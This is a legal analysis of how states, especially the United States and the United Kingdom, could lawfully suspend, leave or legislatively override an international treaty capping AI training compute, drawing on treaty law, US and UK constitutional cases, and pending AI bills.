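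Under Article 65, A must notify B of what it intends to do and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If B objects, the two states must look for a settlement. If they haven't reached one after 12 months, either can begin conciliation under the convention, which ends in a non-binding report. (These exact periods may not apply if A or B is not a party to the convention.) A three-month training run could finish during the notice period, so A would plead urgency. A also should not stay silent for long, because under Article 45 it can lose its right to suspend by acquiescing in the breach.

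A may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to induce B to end its breach. They do not require a material breach and can involve a different treaty. For example, A might withhold scientific data it owes B under a research agreement. A must first call on B to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measures must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end once B complies.

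In 1978 arbitrators accepted an American plan to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles, after France had stopped Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris. They could judge whether the American response was proportionate by comparing one set of air routes with another. It would be harder to judge what response is proportionate to an AI training run that exceeded a treaty limit.

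Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. A's most obvious reply is to let its own developers exceed the cap, but it cannot undo what they learn from those runs when B repeals its Act. A would do better to stop selling B chips that no treaty obliges it to sell. Stopping those sales is unfriendly but lawful even without a breach by B, so the limits on countermeasures do not apply.

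### When other parties are still complying

Suppose C and D have joined the treaty and obey it. Under Article 60(2), a party specially affected by B's breach may suspend the treaty between itself and B. This works for duties that A owes to each state separately, as A can turn away B's inspectors and still admit C's. But A cannot exceed the cap towards B alone, because a model that A's developers train above the cap may endanger C and D as much as B's model does. Countermeasures have the same limit, since A may withhold only what it owes to B.

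The other parties can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, which gives C and D a veto. A could act without them under Article 60(2)(c), which covers treaties where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind. A compute cap fits this description well if its parties feared that any single model above the limit could cause a catastrophe, but less well if the cap had a wide safety margin and B's developer exceeded it by 5 per cent.

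If A suspends the cap for itself, C and D may do the same, and one statute in B could lawfully end everyone's restraint. It would be better for C and D to keep observing the cap while making claims and taking countermeasures of their own. The articles on state responsibility allow this because a breach that radically changes every party's position injures each of them.

### Leaving the treaty lawfully

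B could have avoided the breach by leaving the treaty first. Article 54 allows a party to withdraw under the treaty's own terms or at any time with every party's consent. This treaty requires 12 months' notice. Passing the Act could not replace that notice, because Article 67 requires a written instrument addressed to the other parties. If someone other than the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs it, the other parties may ask for proof of the signer's authority.

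Under Article 44, B would normally have to leave the whole treaty, so it could not drop the cap while keeping its right to inspect A's data centres. B could revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it took effect. Leaving would not cancel A's claims for earlier breaches.

If the treaty had no exit clause, Article 56 would let B withdraw only if the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied such a right. Even then, B would have to give at least 12 months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN's Human Rights Committee answered that the nature of the covenant ruled out withdrawal.

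Security treaties usually include an exit clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. These treaties mainly regulate how a single state leaves. Some require that state to name the extraordinary events behind its decision, and the other parties may then dispute the withdrawal, as happened when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

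A government that wants to leave sooner may argue that AI has changed too much for the treaty to still bind it. Article 62 allows withdrawal on this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

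Hungary relied on this rule in the Danube case, citing the end of communism, the project's worsening economics and advances in environmental knowledge. The Court rejected the plea and said that the new knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. States would cap computation because they expected AI to advance quickly, so B's case would be even weaker. Better algorithms might let B's developers build far more capable models within the cap, but B would still have to keep training runs below the same limit.

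Finke suggests a more plausible case for Article 62, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. This might well remove the basis on which B agreed to the cap. But the danger is foreseeable enough that Finke uses a similar scenario to choose a notice period, and it increases the disadvantage to B of keeping to the cap without enlarging B's obligation. I would not expect a tribunal to excuse B, so a state that worries about outsiders should ask for an express clause.

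### Political commitments and binding declarations

If the cap were only a political commitment, B would owe no reparation for its Act. A also could not take countermeasures, such as withholding the data it owes under the research agreement, because countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach of international law.

A state can, however, bind itself by its own declaration, as Norway did over Greenland. In 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, the French president and ministers said that the current series would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. No other state had to accept the promise or offer anything in return. When France resumed underground testing in 1995,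 the Court refused to reopen New Zealand's case because its earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

If B's president publicly promised that B would permit no run above a stated size, the promise might therefore bind the country, and a later Act permitting such runs could lead to a breach, just as it could under a treaty. But courts are reluctant to find that a state meant to bind itself this way. In 1986 the International Court held that a remark Mali's president made to the press about a border dispute was not binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made an ordinary agreement. The United States and China could also have made an ordinary agreement in Shenzhen, which is another reason to doubt that their understanding on military AI binds either country.

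## When the United States Congress can displace an AI agreement

If B is the United States, a clear Act of Congress permitting larger training runs would prevail in American courts over an earlier compute cap, however the President had agreed to it. But some ways of agreeing to a cap need far more votes than others, and some give developers and later Presidents more room to ignore it.

### Four ways to agree to a cap

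In American constitutional law, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in international law. It covers only agreements that two-thirds of the senators present have approved. Any other binding international agreement is an executive agreement, which the President makes either with the approval of both houses of Congress or on his own authority. A compute cap in any of these forms would be a treaty for A. The President can also make a political commitment.

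The Senate route is the hardest because a treaty needs 67 votes when every senator is present. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won that month's midterm elections and will hold 56 Senate seats from January. A treaty would therefore need 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

Even a treaty approved by the Senate might not bind AI developers. American courts can apply a treaty without implementing legislation only if it is self-executing, and *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how much the wording can matter. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of other Mexicans in the same position, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.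 The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling created an international obligation. But under the UN Charter each member only "undertakes to comply" with such rulings, and the majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act, which judges could not enforce by themselves. The Court also held that the President could not turn the ruling into domestic law alone, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

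If the treaty said that each party "undertakes to ensure" that no developer exceeds the compute cap, an American judge would probably wait in the same way for Congress to pass a law before enforcing it. Even if negotiators wrote instead that no person shall train a model above the cap, the Senate could attach a declaration that the treaty is not self-executing, as it often does with human rights treaties. American lawyers also generally accept that only a statute can create a crime or spend public money, which is partly why Congress passed a separate Act for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A cap with prison sentences and paid inspectors would need one too.

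If the President submits the agreement to both houses instead, a simple majority in each is enough, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Congress approved the USMCA this way. In 1972 it also approved a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers, which is probably the closest arms control precedent for a compute cap. The freeze is a good precedent for procedure but a weaker one for enforcement, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot see how much computation a data centre is using. The Act that approves the agreement can also impose the cap on developers, set penalties and provide a budget, so Congress does not have to pass a separate law after the United States joins.

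Congress can limit an agreement's domestic effect in the Act that approves it. When it approved the USMCA, Congress denied effect to any provision that conflicts with federal law. If it now passed an audit law demanding source code from Canadian developers, an American court would apply that law even if it conflicted with Article 19.16 of the agreement. The court would do the same if the audit law had come first. Canada would have to complain to a trade panel.

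A President can make an agreement on his own authority without a vote in Congress, but he can bind developers only with powers he already has. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without a statute, and an order to stop a private training run would raise the same objection. Existing statutes might support part of the agreement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which is a much weaker measure than forbidding them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

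The President's sole agreements face two further limits. First, courts generally do not let them override an existing statute. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one with Canada on potato imports because Congress had prescribed a different procedure. Second, a 1961 arms control statute requires the Senate's consent or an Act of Congress before the President limits American armaments in a "militarily significant manner". An opponent of the compute cap could argue that frontier models are armaments. That argument is weak for a chatbot but stronger for a model that the armed forces use to attack computer networks.

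A political commitment is the easiest kind of agreement to make and to abandon. President Obama made one in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018 without a vote in either house of Congress.

| Form of the compute cap | Votes to join | Statute needed to bind developers? | Can a later statute displace it? | Can the President leave alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
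| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | In practice, yes | Yes | Presidents have done so, but the law is unsettled |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house | Yes, and the approving Act can do it | Yes | Probably, but the Act stays in force unless it provides otherwise |
| President's sole agreement | None | Yes, unless an existing statute is enough | Yes | Yes |
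| Political commitment | None | Yes, unless an existing statute is enough | Nothing binding to displace, but a statute can block it | Yes, at once |

State Department officials use eight criteria from their manual to choose between a Senate treaty and an executive agreement. The sponsors of the *No WHO Pandemic Preparedness Treaty Without Senate Approval Act*, which the House of Representatives passed in 2024, copied these criteria into the bill. Several of them would give officials reason to send a compute cap to the Senate or to both houses, because the cap would carry risks for the whole nation, could not work without further legislation, and might affect state laws. Past practice also counts, and Presidents have usually taken major arms control agreements to the Senate. But officials may also consider how quickly they need the agreement. If a dangerous training run were a few weeks away,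 they would have more reason to choose a sole executive agreement, perhaps a short one that kept the cap in place while Congress debated a permanent version. Congress's preference is another criterion, so even a bill that never becomes law can have some influence.

### When courts find that Congress has overridden a treaty

Under the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes are both "the supreme Law of the Land", and neither ranks above the other. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipping companies argued that a 50-cent tax on each foreign passenger they landed violated treaties with friendly countries. The Supreme Court held that a treaty, as domestic law, is subject to "enforcement, modification, or repeal" by Congress. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), sugar importers invoked a treaty with the Dominican Republic against a later tariff. They lost because the tariff was more recent,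 under what became known as the later-in-time rule.

Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer, had lived in San Francisco for twelve years when he left to visit China in 1887, carrying an official certificate that entitled him to return. An Act of Congress cancelled all such certificates about a week before his ship docked in October 1888. In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), the Supreme Court accepted that the Act violated treaties with China but upheld it. China's only remedy was to protest to the American government. A would be in the same position if a later Act let a developer in the United States exceed the cap.

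The rule also works the other way, so a self-executing treaty cap on training compute would displace an older statute that allowed larger runs. Congress could then override the cap only by clearly expressing a purpose to do so. In the 1920s American coastguards could board ships within 12 miles of the coast, until a 1924 treaty with Britain limited searches of British ships to those within an hour's sailing. Congress re-enacted the 12-mile rule in 1930. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court held that the treaty still protected a British ship carrying liquor 11½ miles out, because the ship was too slow to reach the coast in an hour and Congress had not clearly expressed a purpose to change the treaty's limit.

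This decision rests on the American version of consistent interpretation, which goes back to *Murray v. The Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804). A navy captain had seized the ship under a law against trading with France, although its owner had become a Danish subject. Chief Justice John Marshall held that judges should not read an Act of Congress as violating international law if any other reading is possible.

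Federal courts have differed on whether similar statutory language is clear enough to override a treaty. In *Diggs v. Shultz*, the Rhodesian chrome case, the judges had no doubt that Congress had passed the Byrd Amendment to take the United States out of the UN boycott, "in blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings". Sixteen years later, another federal court reached the opposite conclusion about a statute with a very similar "notwithstanding" clause.

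That case concerned the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had kept an observer mission at the United Nations in New York since the 1970s. In December 1987 Congress made it unlawful to maintain any PLO office in the United States "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The United States had agreed in the 1947 treaty governing the UN's headquarters not to obstruct people whom the UN invites there. In January 1988 the UN invoked that treaty's procedure for settling disputes, which leads to arbitration, and on 2 March the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to take part. Nine days later the Attorney General ordered the mission to close. In April the Court answered unanimously that the United States had to arbitrate. The American government asked a federal court in New York to close the mission instead of going to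 arbitration.

Judge Edmund Palmieri refused in June 1988. He accepted that Congress could override the headquarters treaty, but he did not think that it had. The Act mentioned neither the mission nor the treaty, its "notwithstanding" clause referred to laws and not to treaties, and members of Congress had disagreed about what they were doing. He therefore read the Act as covering other PLO offices only. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open. (George Shultz, the Treasury Secretary whom Diggs had sued, was by then Secretary of State, and his department had warned that closing the mission would breach the treaty.)

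The two cases are hard to reconcile on the text alone, because the Byrd Amendment did not mention Rhodesia or the UN either. But Congress had debated it as a way out of the Rhodesian boycott, and it would have had little purpose without that effect, whereas the PLO statute still had a purpose if the mission stayed open. So the test seems to be whether a judge can read the statute in a way that gives it a sensible purpose and keeps the treaty intact.

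An Act permitting larger runs "notwithstanding any international agreement" would easily pass this test. If Congress instead forbade federal agencies to limit computation "notwithstanding any other provision of law", a judge could read this as a ban on new limits that agencies invent themselves, and leave the treaty cap in place. This reading would be more likely if the sponsors had assured their colleagues that the Act would not affect the treaty. It would be worth it for A to get American officials to raise the conflict before the vote. That could backfire, because a Congress that hears the warning and passes the Act anyway has made its intent plain.

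Consistent interpretation may also protect some treaties less than others. In 2010 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now on the Supreme Court, argued that judges should not use this principle to enforce international rules that Congress has not made part of domestic law. He included non-self-executing treaties, and the compute cap would probably be one. If the cap had its own implementing Act, his objection might not matter much, since courts also hesitate to find that one statute has implicitly repealed another.

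### When the President and Congress disagree

A President who wants to keep the cap can veto an Act that contradicts it. To override the veto, Congress needs two-thirds of those voting in each house, so 34 senators can save the cap even if the other 66 vote to end it. In a comparable dispute in 2016, Congress overrode President Obama's veto to let victims of terrorism sue foreign governments, despite his warning that other countries would retaliate by weakening American immunity abroad.

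The veto is less useful when Congress puts the override in a bill that the President needs. The Byrd Amendment was one section of a military authorisation bill that President Nixon signed, and the PLO ban was part of a State Department bill. Members of Congress are now trying to pass AI provisions the same way. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want to put chip export controls into the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. No agreement with China requires such sales today. But if the ban became law and the United States later wanted to offer China chips in return for inspections, the President could not deliver them without another Act.

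Congress can also withhold money. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The office still spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials that May. Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not use its control of spending to dictate how the President conducts diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken the law. Nobody was prosecuted, and Congress kept renewing versions of the ban. If Congress applied such a ban to the new US–China dialogue on AI, the President would have a respectable constitutional argument for continuing to talk, but a much weaker one for paying staff to monitor data centres, since that is the ordinary work of a domestic regulator.

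Congress may instead support a treaty that the President opposes. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan without Congress's approval. Presidents have since withdrawn the United States from several treaties without that approval, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

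Congress has tried to restrict the President's power to withdraw from treaties. A statute of December 2023 forbids the President to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress, and it bars the use of federal funds for an unapproved withdrawal. Courts have not tested the statute. Congress had earlier required 120 days' warning before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, but in May 2020 the first Trump administration gave notice to the other parties without waiting. The Justice Department then concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional.

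A law modelled on the NATO statute might therefore not keep the United States in a treaty that caps compute, because A could probably rely on a withdrawal notice signed by the President even if he broke that law by signing it. The implementing Act is better protection, because the President cannot repeal it by leaving the treaty. Developers would remain under the cap unless Congress had written the Act to expire with the treaty. A hostile President could still tell prosecutors not to enforce the Act. If Congress expects this, it could let state governments or private citizens sue to enforce the cap.

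### Blocking an agreement in advance

Members of Congress can act against an agreement before it is made. In January 2026, Senator John Barrasso and 23 other Republicans introduced the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*. President Obama had joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left it, rejoined it and left it again as the presidency changed hands. DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals*, describes the bill as an attempt to stop a future Democratic administration from rejoining the agreement.

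The bill would treat any agreement to enter or re-enter a climate accord as a treaty that needs the Senate's consent. It would also bar federal spending to "implement, enforce, or otherwise comply with" a climate agreement that lacks this consent. If the bill said "AI training" instead of "greenhouse gas emissions", it would cover a compute cap that the President had accepted alone. The spending ban would also cover a cap that both houses had approved by simple majorities. But the later Act approving that cap could lift the ban, so a law like this mainly restrains a President who acts without Congress.

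The House bill on the World Health Organization (WHO) would likewise treat any WHO agreement on pandemics as needing the Senate's consent, but it goes further by limiting the agreement's use in court. Until the Senate consented, the agreement would have no effect in American law, and litigants could not even cite it to show that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily. If an AI version were in force, somebody challenging an agency's licence for an oversized training run could not use the President's unratified agreement with A as evidence.

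Warren Davidson of Ohio opened the House debate for the supporters by saying that the bill would keep the Biden administration from circumventing Congress (*Congressional Record*). The Biden White House objected in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2024) that Presidents have always made international agreements in various ways and that the bill would "improperly purport to constrain" them. Congress has wide power to deny an agreement money and domestic effect, but its power to tell the President which constitutional procedure to use is less clear. The sponsors also included a finding that a treaty provision can have "legal bearing" on Americans only if both houses pass it, which overlooks self-executing treaties.

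The WHO bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Members reintroduced it under the same title in June 2025, as S. 1983 in the Senate and H.R. 4207 in the House, and both went to committee. Sixteen Republican senators had already introduced a related bill, the *Defending American Sovereignty in Global Pandemics Act* (2025). The American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the climate bill after its introduction. These pending bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and Democratic committee chairs are unlikely to revive them. But Congress does sometimes pass blocking statutes, as it did in 2012 against the EU's charges for aviation emissions.

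It is unclear whether any member has introduced an AI equivalent. One would be easy to draft, and its sponsor could borrow the argument from Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But Republicans have little to block before 2029, because Trump already opposes such an agreement.

### Members of Congress who want an agreement

In the autumn of 2026 the most prominent proposals in Congress went the other way. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. As described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban covers AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The bill would also prohibit systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people,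 modifying their own functions or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. (Sanders had introduced a separate bill for a moratorium on new data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in March.)

The part of the bill closest to a compute cap is a temporary pause. The House version applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year, according to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until the Secretary's department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from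 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justified the pause partly by quoting earlier promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their safeguards proved inadequate.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Under the bill as introduced, the new department would work on this with the State Department. Congress can adopt such a policy, but it can do little to make an unwilling President negotiate seriously. Roll Call reports that Casar had encountered objections to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

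One answer to that objection is that a domestic ban would make it easier to join an agreement later. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention, which restricts mercury, without a vote in Congress, reasoning that existing American law was enough to carry it out. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar ban, a later President could accept a matching international limit in the same way. The mercury convention was much less controversial than a cap on AI training, so opponents would probably challenge the President's authority. The limit would also depend on the statute behind it, so Congress would be overriding the agreement if it repealed the ban while the agreement was in force.

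Neither house has voted on the bill. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 and Casar in the House as H.R. 10538, and both versions went to committee. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass, but Republicans controlled Congress then. Sanders now plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The elections improve its chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Trump would probably veto it because, as The Standard notes, his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before the release of new models. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats on at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so with full attendance they would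 need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

Other members asked Trump to negotiate directly. On the day Sanders unveiled his bill, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to the President before his meeting with Xi Jinping. They wanted a formal agreement on how developers build, test and use advanced models, with technical means of verifying compliance, and asked him to consider a mutual pause. *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, adds that the senators compared the task with American–Soviet arms control and did not want talks with China to delay American safeguards. House Democrats had sent a similar letter five days earlier.

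A letter from senators has no legal force. Since they wrote, the two governments have announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and Bessent has described an oral understanding on military decisions, but no formal agreement or mutual pause has followed. The letter does give some idea of how a treaty might fare. Seventeen senators signed it, none of them Republican, and a treaty needs 67 votes. Van Hollen also ran for leader of the Senate Democrats and lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. In September IANS reported that Schumer was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to chips. Such restrictions are compatible with an agreement on AI safety but would take away something the United States could offer in return.

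### State AI laws and international agreements

The liveliest argument over AI legislation in Washington is about state law. Republicans and technology companies want a single national standard that would displace, or pre-empt, state rules, but Congress has not passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would displace some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither an order nor a policy statement is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the President nor the commission has the power to displace state law.

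In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* singled out the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the most exposed. In July the two representatives introduced the main AI bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping stricter state laws in force and displacing only weaker ones. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported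 that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Opinion outside Congress is also moving towards dividing AI regulation between the federal government and the states. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the country's governors want the federal government to handle national and international risks, while the states keep their authority over how people use AI in areas they already regulate. A Republican legislator from Utah similarly said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, at a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Under this division, a compute cap would be a federal responsibility.

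An international agreement can displace state law even if Congress never passes one of these bills. Self-executing treaties prevail over state law just as federal statutes do, including statutes that implement a treaty. Missouri lost a case on this in 1920, when it tried to stop federal officers from protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain.

State laws can also fail because they interfere with federal policy abroad. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later Congress imposed sanctions that the President could tighten or lift as the Burmese government's behaviour changed. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Although the law had much the same aim as the federal sanctions, it was stricter, and the President could not offer to lift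 it. By the same reasoning, a California cap at half the treaty level might be vulnerable. A would have no complaint about the lower cap, but a President who had negotiated the treaty level could argue that California had undermined the agreement, especially if the implementing Act gave him discretion over the limit.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to publish details of policies they sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. President Clinton had meanwhile made a sole executive agreement with Germany for a compensation fund of ten billion Deutschmarks. No federal statute displaced California's law, and nothing in the agreement expressly did so. The Supreme Court still held, by five votes to four, that the law interfered with the President's policy of settling the claims through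 the fund and voluntary cooperation.

Suppose the President agreed with China that each government would keep reports of dangerous AI incidents confidential, while a state required developers to publish them. A developer could cite *Garamendi* and refuse to publish. The state would reply that five years later, in *Medellín*, the Court explained *Garamendi* as part of a long practice of settling claims against foreign governments and companies. AI safety has no such history. The state probably has the better argument, and it would have an even stronger one if the arrangement were only a political commitment, as the existing incident channel appears to be.

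## Parliaments whose treaties need an Act to take effect at home

The United Kingdom is dualist, so Parliament could block a treaty's compute cap by not enacting it or, like Congress, by passing a contrary Act. Canada, which has a similar system, once tried the opposite of an override by passing a statute that ordered an unwilling government to carry out a treaty. The statute failed to make the government comply, which is relevant to a British MP's proposal for a law requiring ministers to negotiate a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

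### From signature to statute

Suppose the UK is state B. Ministers negotiate and sign the treaty under the royal prerogative, powers the Crown holds without a grant from Parliament. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, they must then publish the treaty and lay a copy before both Houses. They may ratify it after 21 sitting days without a vote in favour, unless either House has resolved that they should not. Only days on which both Houses sit count, so the period usually lasts about five weeks, or longer if it runs into a recess.

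If the unelected House of Lords objects to a treaty, ministers can still ratify it after making a statement explaining why. If the elected House of Commons objects, the statement starts a new 21-day period in which the Commons can object again, UK Parliament's *Treaty* explains. The Commons could in theory keep objecting indefinitely, but it has never objected to a treaty under the 2010 Act, according to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*. The Lords have objected once, in January 2024, but ministers ratified the treaty that April.

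A minister can also skip the 21 days in "exceptional circumstances", which the Act does not define, provided that neither House has already objected. An agreement to stop a dangerous training run within weeks might qualify. The procedure does not cover political commitments. In a Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, one speaker complained that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, and that governments can often choose a non-binding form.

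None of these steps puts a duty on a developer. The classic case is *The Parlement Belge* (1879), about a Belgian mail ship that had collided with a tug at Dover. The British government had agreed by treaty to give such ships the immunity of warships, but the judge held that only Parliament could take away the tug owners' right to sue. The Belgian side won on appeal, on other grounds. If the UK ratified the compute cap but Parliament passed no Act to enforce it, a developer in London could lawfully exceed the cap and put the UK in breach of the treaty.

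Inaction is also easier than passing a contrary Act, which needs a majority in the Commons and a text that A can protest against. An implementing bill can fail because ministers give its place in the timetable to something else, and they can tell A each year that the bill is coming.

British governments usually avoid this kind of breach by waiting to ratify until the legislation is ready, so if Parliament does not act, the treaty does not bind the UK. The UK signed the Hague Convention on protecting cultural property in war in 1954 but ratified it only in 2017, after Parliament passed the necessary Act. The government had objected to parts of the convention for decades, but it announced in 2004 that it would ratify and published a draft bill in 2008, so at least the last nine years of delay were mostly due to a lack of parliamentary time. A should still prefer this order, because A would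 know that the UK was not yet bound and could hold back its own ratification.

Parliament would have to write frontier AI legislation almost from scratch. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords in January 2026 that the government had promised binding AI regulation in July 2024 but had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

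Many people who study this procedure think it gives Parliament too little power. The Hansard Society describes it as a relic of another era, and PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties* calls the UK an international outlier. Defenders reply that Parliament gets its say when it passes the implementing legislation, according to a briefing paper from CITP, a trade policy research centre. That argument is weak for a defence pact that needs no new law, but much stronger for a compute cap, which would have little effect in the UK without an Act. MPs could not amend the treaty, but they could add exemptions to the Act that would breach it.

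### Three attempts to legislate against a treaty

If Parliament did enact the cap, a later majority could repeal or contradict it. British judges, too, practise consistent interpretation, so an override needs clear words. Three recent bills contained such words, and in each case the government asked Parliament to use them. An override requested by the government is the usual danger in Britain, where the party that controls the executive normally has a majority in the Commons too.

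The first was the Internal Market Bill of September 2020. The UK's withdrawal agreement with the European Union had taken effect that February. Its Northern Ireland Protocol kept the province under many EU rules on goods, to avoid checks at the land border with Ireland. Clause 42 of the bill let ministers set aside export paperwork for goods leaving Northern Ireland for Great Britain, and clause 43 let them limit the effect of EU subsidy rules. Clause 45 gave these powers effect "notwithstanding any relevant international or domestic law". The Northern Ireland Secretary, Brandon Lewis, told MPs that the bill would break international law "in a very specific and limited way".

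Courts could not have struck down the ministers' regulations for breaching the agreement. After amendments in the Commons, challengers could still have sought judicial review on ordinary grounds within a strict time limit, and MPs would have had to vote again before ministers could use the powers.

On 1 October, with the bill still before Parliament, the EU began legal proceedings for breach of the agreement's duty of good faith. Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, warned that an American trade deal depended on respect for the 1998 peace settlement in Northern Ireland. The Lords removed the clauses by 433 votes to 165. The Commons restored them, but ministers dropped them in December after agreeing with the EU on how the Protocol would work, and the Act passed that month without them. Supporters credited the clauses with winning concessions. That claim is hard to test, because both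 sides needed a settlement before the new arrangements began in January.

The Northern Ireland Protocol Bill of June 2022 went much further. Clause 2 would have ended the domestic effect of any part of the Protocol that the bill or later regulations "excluded", including rules on customs and subsidies and the role of the EU's Court of Justice. British judges would have had to stop applying the excluded parts, but they could still have reviewed the regulations ministers made to exclude more parts.

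This time the government denied that it was breaking international law. It pleaded necessity, which the International Law Commission accepts only if the breach is the state's sole means of protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and only if the state did not help to cause the situation. Critics pointed out that the UK had agreed to the Protocol less than three years earlier and had not used its safeguard clause. A government that wanted to abandon a compute cap would probably make the same plea, for example if a rival outside the treaty were about to overtake it. That peril might be more convincing than customs delays, but the government would have to explain why it could not use the treaty's exit clause.

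The EU revived one suspended legal case within days and opened others. The Commons passed the bill in July 2022, but the government halted it in the Lords while negotiating with the EU. In February 2023 the two sides agreed on the Windsor Framework, which eased the movement of goods to Northern Ireland. The UK then abandoned the bill, and the EU dropped its cases.

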